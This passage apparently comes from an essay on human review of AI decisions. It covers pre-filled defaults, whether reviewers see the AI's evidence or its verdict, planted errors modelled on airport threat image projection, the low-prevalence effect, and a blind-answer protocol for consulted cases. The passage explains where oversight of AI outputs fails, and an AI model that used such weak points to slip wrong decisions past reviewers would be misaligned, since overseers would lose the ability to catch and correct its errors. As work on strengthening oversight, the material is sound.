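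This decline also occurred without a prompt, so habituation to the prompt does not explain it. Staff who fall behind schedule or get tired may drop whatever can wait. A break can relieve tiredness, but it may do little for someone who has learned that a prompt is nearly always irrelevant, as hospital doctors who override most drug warnings probably have. The fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers could come from tiredness or habituation. Shorter shifts would help tired reviewers, while habituated ones need fewer prompts or prompts that matter more often.

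The effects of defaults last longer than those of prompts. Three of the studies in the hospital review followed a changed default for a year or more, and all three found that the effect persisted. This makes sense because a default works on people who are not paying attention, while a prompt works only if they notice it. A forcing design that looks effective in its first week may therefore lose its effect while a pre-filled answer continues to influence people as strongly as before.

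Christiano's scheme consults people too rarely to tire them. That advantage disappears if the same reviewer also approves hundreds of routine requests a day on a screen that looks the same, so consulted cases should have their own form.

### Evidence without the verdict

A system that has examined a case has information that could help the reviewer, and hiding all of it is wasteful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the opposite danger, that a rater "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. A middle course is to show the reviewer the system's findings but not its conclusion.

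*Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind study that also tested bonuses, compared nine ways of showing an AI fact-checker's work to raters, who judged whether sentences from Gemini models were accurate. The fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences (out of 1,918) on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on 60.5% of these, less often than people working alone.

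Only the version that showed the search results and selected quotations, without reasoning or a verdict, significantly improved raters' accuracy. When the AI's own verdict was right, 79.3% of their answers were right with this evidence, compared with 71.3% without help. When the AI's verdict was wrong, 64.0% were right with the evidence and 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

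Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 84–86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. A bare list of search results made no difference in either case. Neither did a "debate" that showed two complete arguments for opposite verdicts, possibly because raters ignored it.

The researchers then let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to human raters. When several raters saw quotations and decided by majority vote, the combination was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone.

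The benefit did not last. By a later round, the pool of raters had more practice, and unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Help that suits beginners can apparently hinder experienced raters, so a company would have to repeat such a test as its reviewers gain experience.

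Two things limit what this means for consulted cases. The coin selects cases at random, so most would be ones on which the system is confident, while the main result concerns cases on which it is unsure. Also, a label based on quotations the system chose is not independent in Dai's sense, even though the reviewer does not see the answer, because the quotations will leave out anything the system overlooked.

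### A disputed refund on six screens

Suppose an online shop's AI assistant refuses to refund a pair of headphones because the customer asked 41 days after delivery and the limit is 30. The shop's policy counts from the day the customer first reports a fault, and an old chat in the file shows that this customer reported one on day 20, so the refusal was wrong. The coin comes up heads, and a reviewer has to judge the refusal.

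The figures below are illustrative, and the share of reviewers who read the file is a guess for each screen. Reviewers who read the whole file take three minutes and reach the right answer 90% of the time. Reviewers who don't read it take five seconds and side with the refusal, because most late claims fail. Writing a reason takes 20 seconds.

| Screen | Reviewers who read | Average time | Wrong labels |
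|---|---|---|---|
| "Refusal correct" already filled in | 40% | 75 s | 64% |
| The same, with a reason required only to disagree | 40% | 80 s | 73% |
| Two buttons, neither selected, refusal shown | 50% | 93 s | 55% |
| Pre-filled, with a one-minute wait and a reason for either answer | 60% | 152 s | 46% |
| Quotations from the file, no decision shown | 70% | 86 s | 37% or 100% |
| Answer first, then the assistant's decision | 76% | 148 s | 32% |

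On the second screen, a quarter of the reviewers who spot the mistake let it pass to avoid writing. The 76% for the last screen is the share of rounds in which Caplin and Martin's students paid attention when there was no default. That screen includes ten seconds for looking at the assistant's decision afterwards.

A model that learns the most common label would keep refusing such refunds under the first three screens. It would correct itself by a narrow margin under the fourth and a wider one under the last. The guesses are too rough to show that active choice fails and friction succeeds in practice, but the example shows how a modest change in reading can change the majority label.

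The quotations take two minutes to read instead of three, but the error rate depends on which ones the assistant picked. If they include the chat from day 20, only 37% of labels are wrong. But the assistant refused the refund because it overlooked that chat, so it probably didn't quote it, and then every reviewer who relies on the quotations will get the case wrong. A link to the full file would help only the reviewers who open it.

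Pre-filling takes about half as long as answering first, but the time per correct label is nearly the same, at 208 seconds for pre-filling and 216 for answering first. The pre-filled form saves time almost entirely by collecting fewer judgments, and it mixes them with approvals that look identical. Asking reviewers about fewer cases would save as much time and leave a cleaner record.

Answering first adds 73 seconds to each consultation. Over a million decisions, that adds up to about 12 minutes at Christiano's consultation rate, or about 400 hours if the human is consulted on one decision in fifty.

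Answering first also requires hiding the assistant's answer from the reviewer. The question on the screen should be "Should this customer get a refund?" rather than "Was the refusal right?", which reveals that answer, and the chat transcript has to stop before the assistant's last message. If the reviewer grants a refund that the assistant refused, the shop can store the reviewer's answer as the label and ask a colleague to decide what the customer gets.

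## Measuring attention with planted errors and blind answers

The refund example relied on guesses about how many reviewers read the file. A company can measure this during ordinary work by showing reviewers some answers it knows are wrong, or by asking them for some answers without showing them the system's. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, lists detecting and overriding wrong AI outputs among the measures of whether oversight works. Planted errors make this easier to measure because the company knows those answers are wrong, whereas nobody knows which of the system's ordinary outputs are.

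### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports have planted errors for more than twenty years. A system called threat image projection (TIP) adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener checks the same bag again without it, so a planted image never replaces a real inspection. EU rules require extra training for screeners who catch too few.

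The US Transportation Security Administration says on its page *Threat Image Projection* (TIP) that the fake images keep officers "focused and attentive" and let the agency evaluate each officer individually. The evidence that TIP measures performance is stronger than the evidence that it keeps people alert.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million plants shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of those items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the plants had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% detection rate to about 85%. Screeners caught plants more often than real items, so the score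 on the plants is useful for comparing screeners but overstates how many real items they would find.

Scoring individual screeners reliably takes many plants. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, which took between 159 and 324 plants, depending on the period. The number grew as hit rates rose, because plants that nearly everyone catches don't distinguish good screeners from poor ones. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) had found the same problem in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. With easy plants, screeners' scores on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 after seven months. With harder images, prepared for checked baggage, the correlation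 reached 0.70 after one month.

A screener who flags every bag catches every planted threat. Hofer and Schwaninger found that some cabin screeners almost never raised an alarm on bags without a planted threat, while one flagged 19% of them. In the checked-baggage system, half of the inserted images were harmless, so the researchers could measure false alarms. A review team also needs cases where the default is known to be right. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

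Companies that hire online workers to label data run a similar check: they mix in test questions with known answers and stop using workers who get too many wrong. These questions also work when the answer field starts blank, so they can show whether people read the case at all, while planted errors show whether people still read it when they could simply accept the answer already filled in.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

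People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but Evans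 and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

The rarity of each particular kind of target can affect how often people spot it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

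In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. The largest shifts came from small studies, so the average is probably too high.

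If a system is right 98% of the time, a reviewer has to find one wrong default for every 49 right ones. In Caplin and Martin's model, good defaults make people stop looking. People who do look can still miss errors because of the low-prevalence effect, since a doubt that would make them reject an answer from a poor system may not be enough to make them reject one from a good system.

People may also miss rare targets because of inattention or haste. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to inattention. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found far fewer misses when people could correct a hasty response. An undo button is therefore worth having, although later experiments found that it did not help with difficult searches.

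The laboratory effect may overstate the problem for overseers. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and reviewers of consulted cases usually don't learn this. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen a category as its members become rare. An overseer who seldom sees a bad decision might start rejecting decisions that once seemed fine. A system that learns from those answers could not distinguish this drift from a considered change of mind.

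### Do plants keep people alert?

If people miss errors because errors are rare, planting more of them might help. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including forced delays and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and this also increased false alarms.

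Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the planted targets through the task instead. In one experiment, students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials, and 50 extra trials contained a planted target. When every planted target was the same letter, students found more genuine examples of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that participants looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently planted letter.

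The plants worked even when students weren't told about them afterwards, so the extra targets seem to have mattered more than the feedback. Students who got feedback detected more targets overall (75% against 68%), but their lead was about as large in the blocks without plants, so some of that lead may reflect a difference between the two groups.

This suggests that planting wrong digits would train reviewers to look for wrong digits. People in the emissions experiment already caught most of these errors but few of the figures that broke the definitions. A company that plants only errors that are easy to invent would make reviewers more vigilant about the errors they already tend to catch.

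Plants can also make people more likely to object without improving their judgment. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared two simulated screening methods that required the same amount of work. In one, two people independently searched every image. In the other, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on plants. When the targets were realistic blurred discs, people who saw plants found more targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in their ability to tell targets from distractors. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

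Plants were far more common in these experiments than at airports, which plant items in at most a few per cent of bags. They raised the share of trials with a target to 25% in Becker and colleagues' first experiment and to 44% in Chen and Howe's. Becker and colleagues cite a field study in which airports that adopted TIP detected more threats than airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But US performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot check the size of the benefit. A reviewer who sees one plant in twenty cases may become a little more alert, but the experiments give little reason to count on it.

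### How many plants a measurement takes

If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the 95% margin of error on their catch rate is about 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command about 14% of the time. Measuring a catch rate near that level to within 5 percentage points takes about 185 planted errors (1.96² × 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 185). Measuring a rate near 50% with the same precision takes about 385.

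A total of 185 plants is a lot for a scheme that rarely consults people. Suppose the company adds one plant for every 20 consulted cases. It then needs 3,700 consulted cases, which would take 370 million decisions at Christiano's rate of 0.001%. If it consults a person on one decision in fifty, it needs 185,000 decisions. The company could add plants faster, since it does not have to wait for the coin, but reviewers would soon notice that wrong answers had become common. If each review takes an hour, the 185 plants also take up to 185 hours to review and produce no training labels.

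Pooling results across machines helps because the catch rate describes the reviewers, not any one machine. A person who reviews five decisions a day for many machines sees about 1,250 decisions a year, and about 60 plants. Three such people would see 185 plants a year, enough to estimate the team's catch rate but too few to rank its members by the standard that Buser and colleagues recommend. Their screeners saw an average of 345 plants every six months.

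The company needs far fewer planted errors to answer a cruder question. Suppose it only wants a warning when reviewers miss most errors, and investigates if they catch two or fewer of ten planted errors. A team that catches 14% of errors on average will trigger the warning about 85% of the time, and a team that catches half will trigger it about 5% of the time. Planting ten errors takes 200 consulted cases, or 20 million decisions at Christiano's rate.

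Reviewers may also miss a planted error because the case is too difficult. To separate difficulty from deference, the company can give the same case to other reviewers with a blank field. If 80% of them answer correctly, but only 60% of the reviewers shown the planted error reject it, the rate of following wrong defaults is about 0.25 (1 − 60/80).

### Blank fields as a yardstick

Blind answers measure deference without planted errors. The company leaves the answer field blank in a random half of the consulted cases, fills in the default in the other half, and compares how often people's answers match the system's. For the team in the earlier yes/no example that mostly follows the default, accepting it inflates agreement by about 11 points, from 86% with a blank field to 97.2% with a default.

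The company divides this gap by the share of blind answers that disagree with the system (0.112 ÷ 0.14 = 0.8) to get the rate at which people follow the default. This assumes that people follow defaults equally often whether or not they would have agreed with the system. Randomising the default avoids that assumption.

About 230 cases per screen would be enough to measure the 11-point gap to within 5 points. The following rate would still be uncertain, between about 0.54 and 0.91, because its estimate depends on the few cases in which people reject the default.

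A second blind answer to the same case gives another check. If each reviewer is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, two reviewers agree on 90.5% of yes/no cases. The 5% error rate can be calculated from that agreement rate, and it means that even a perfect system would match a judging reviewer only 95% of the time. An approval rate of 97.2% is therefore too high to come from judgment alone. For the earlier team that judges every case and is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is 99%, so its 97% approval rate is possible. Collecting a second blind answer on a few cases can therefore distinguish two teams with nearly the same approval rate.

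The check is less reliable if people tend to make the same mistakes, because they then agree more often and look more accurate than they are.

### Recording a view before seeing more

Breast screening has long used pairs of independent readers. At Breast Screen Victoria in Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree, as Chen and Howe describe. Blind readers don't copy each other, but they can still miss the same cancers. If each reader misses 30% of cancers and the misses are unrelated, both miss 9%. If the same cancers are hard for everyone, the share that both miss can be as high as 30%. In Wolfe's experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. The evidence on whether double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect is mixed, according to Becker and colleagues.

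Forensic laboratories withhold information for a similar reason. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. A Justice Department review found that examiners who had seen Mayfield's prints went back to the blurred Madrid print and saw features in it that matched his. The FBI later required examiners to record the features of a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's.

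The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues developed this idea into a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner documents the evidence from the scene before receiving the suspect's sample, and may then revise that record only in writing and within set limits. The examiner still gets the sample needed for comparison, and readers of the record can see what changed after it arrived. A reviewer can likewise record a first answer before seeing the system's prediction.

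### A protocol for consulted cases

A company could combine these methods as follows:

1. The coin selects a case. The screen shows the file, a blank answer field and an option for "I can't tell". It leaves out the system's answer and anything that reveals it.
2. The reviewer answers, and the software locks the answer. This becomes the training label.
3. In one case out of ten, another reviewer also answers blind.
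4. The software shows the system's answer, and the reviewer keeps or revises the first one. The software stores this reply separately. If reviewer and system still disagree, a colleague decides what to do about the case.
5. For every 20 consulted cases, the company adds one with a settled answer and shows a wrong default after the lock. It keeps everything the reviewer enters for this case out of the training data.
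6. The software logs what each screen showed, every answer and the time taken.

The locked answer meets Dai's condition for an independent label. On a planted case, it also shows whether the reviewer could work out the right answer alone. The reply after the lock shows whether the reviewer gives up a right answer for a wrong default. People tend to defend an answer they have committed to, so these replies probably understate how often reviewers would accept a pre-filled answer. If the company also runs an ordinary approval queue, it needs separate planted cases there.

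Planted errors have to stay out of the training data even when the reviewer catches them. The company chose those cases, so including them would make the sample no longer random.

Telling reviewers afterwards which cases were planted gives them some of the feedback they otherwise lack. It also carries a risk known from airport screening, where screeners may assume a bag is safe once the machine shows that nothing was planted in it. The company should therefore not confirm that a case is real until the reviewer has finished with it.

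### What the protocol costs

Suppose reading and judging a case takes ten minutes and skipping it takes five seconds. Reviewers judge 20% of cases when the answer is pre-filled and 76% when the field is blank, as in the refund example. Looking at the system's answer afterwards takes ten seconds.

| Per 1,000 consulted cases | Accept by default | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Cases judged | 200 | 760 |
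| First answers | 34 hours | 127 hours |
| System's answer shown afterwards | – | 3 hours |
| Another blind answer in 100 cases | – | 13 hours |
| 50 planted errors | – | 6 hours |
| **Total** | **34 hours** | **149 hours** |
| Time per case judged | 10.3 minutes | 11.8 minutes |

The totals leave out the colleague who settles disagreements. The protocol takes more than four times as long, mainly because people do the work, but each judgment costs only about 14% more.

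The protocol also gives much better training data than ordinary accept-by-default, but only slightly better data than carefully logged defaults. By the earlier calculation, 1,000 pre-filled labels at a following rate of 0.8 are worth about 40 fully judged ones, or about 110 if the analysis accounts for the default each reviewer saw. In the same 34 hours, the protocol covers about 230 cases, worth about 130 fully judged ones if the thoughtless answers are unrelated to the case. The company can also use the protocol to measure how much its reviewers defer, which it can't do with logged defaults unless someone randomises them.

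At Christiano's rate of ten consultations per million decisions, the protocol takes about 70 minutes longer than accepting by default. At one consultation per fifty decisions, it takes about 2,980 hours per million decisions, compared with 690 for accepting by default. A company that cannot spare the extra time could consult people on about one decision in 216, which would keep the total at 690 hours.

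### Plants that reviewers recognise

Reviewers may learn to tell planted cases from real ones, as airport screeners sometimes do. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images with planted items. The screeners judged that 34% of the planted items looked wrong or implausible, such as a gun placed on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items planted among loose belongings in a tray and 8% for those in bags. Buser and colleagues found that hit rates at the airport they studied rose over four years, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiar images.

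Plants can be convincing when they are real cases. None of the radiologists in the mammogram study reported recognising one, although each saw only about eight in nine months. For an AI system, the best plants are probably its own past mistakes. These are found when a reviewer's blind answer disagrees with the system and a colleague agrees with the reviewer. They resemble the errors reviewers need to catch, and a steady supply of new ones makes it easier to retire old plants. However, they exclude mistakes that people and the system share, because blind answers would not reveal those.

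A company can check whether reviewers recognize planted errors by comparing the catch rate for those errors with the rate for the system's genuine errors on the same screen. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and 40% of genuine errors of similar difficulty, they have probably learned what the planted ones look like. Airports use covert tests for the same purpose.

### Hard questions and quick answers

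A blank field also removes help that a reviewer may need, and a blind answer from a reviewer who doesn't understand the case is mostly noise. Comparing two reviewers' blind answers to the same cases shows where this happens. If reviewers independently get 40% of some kind of yes/no case wrong, two of them agree only 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

For such cases, the company can allow more time, ask a panel, or provide search tools that do not reveal the system's conclusion. If even a panel given a day cannot do better than chance, the accurate label is "I can't tell." The reviewer still gets the system's help after locking in an answer, so collecting the training data need not harm the customer or patient.

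Response times are the easiest measurement to collect and the easiest to misread. A reviewer who answers in five seconds has not read a forty-page file, but may still have judged the case from its first line, as an expert often can. A long response time proves even less, because looking at something doesn't guarantee noticing it. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, people missed 32% of targets in the blocks without plants. They never looked at about 18% of the targets, and they looked straight at another 14% but still missed them.

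Discarding fast answers would also remove many easy cases, so the remaining sample would no longer represent the system's decisions. It is better to use fast answers to choose which cases another reviewer should answer blind. If fast and slow answers to similar cases agree with that reviewer equally often, the fast reviewers are probably quick rather than careless.
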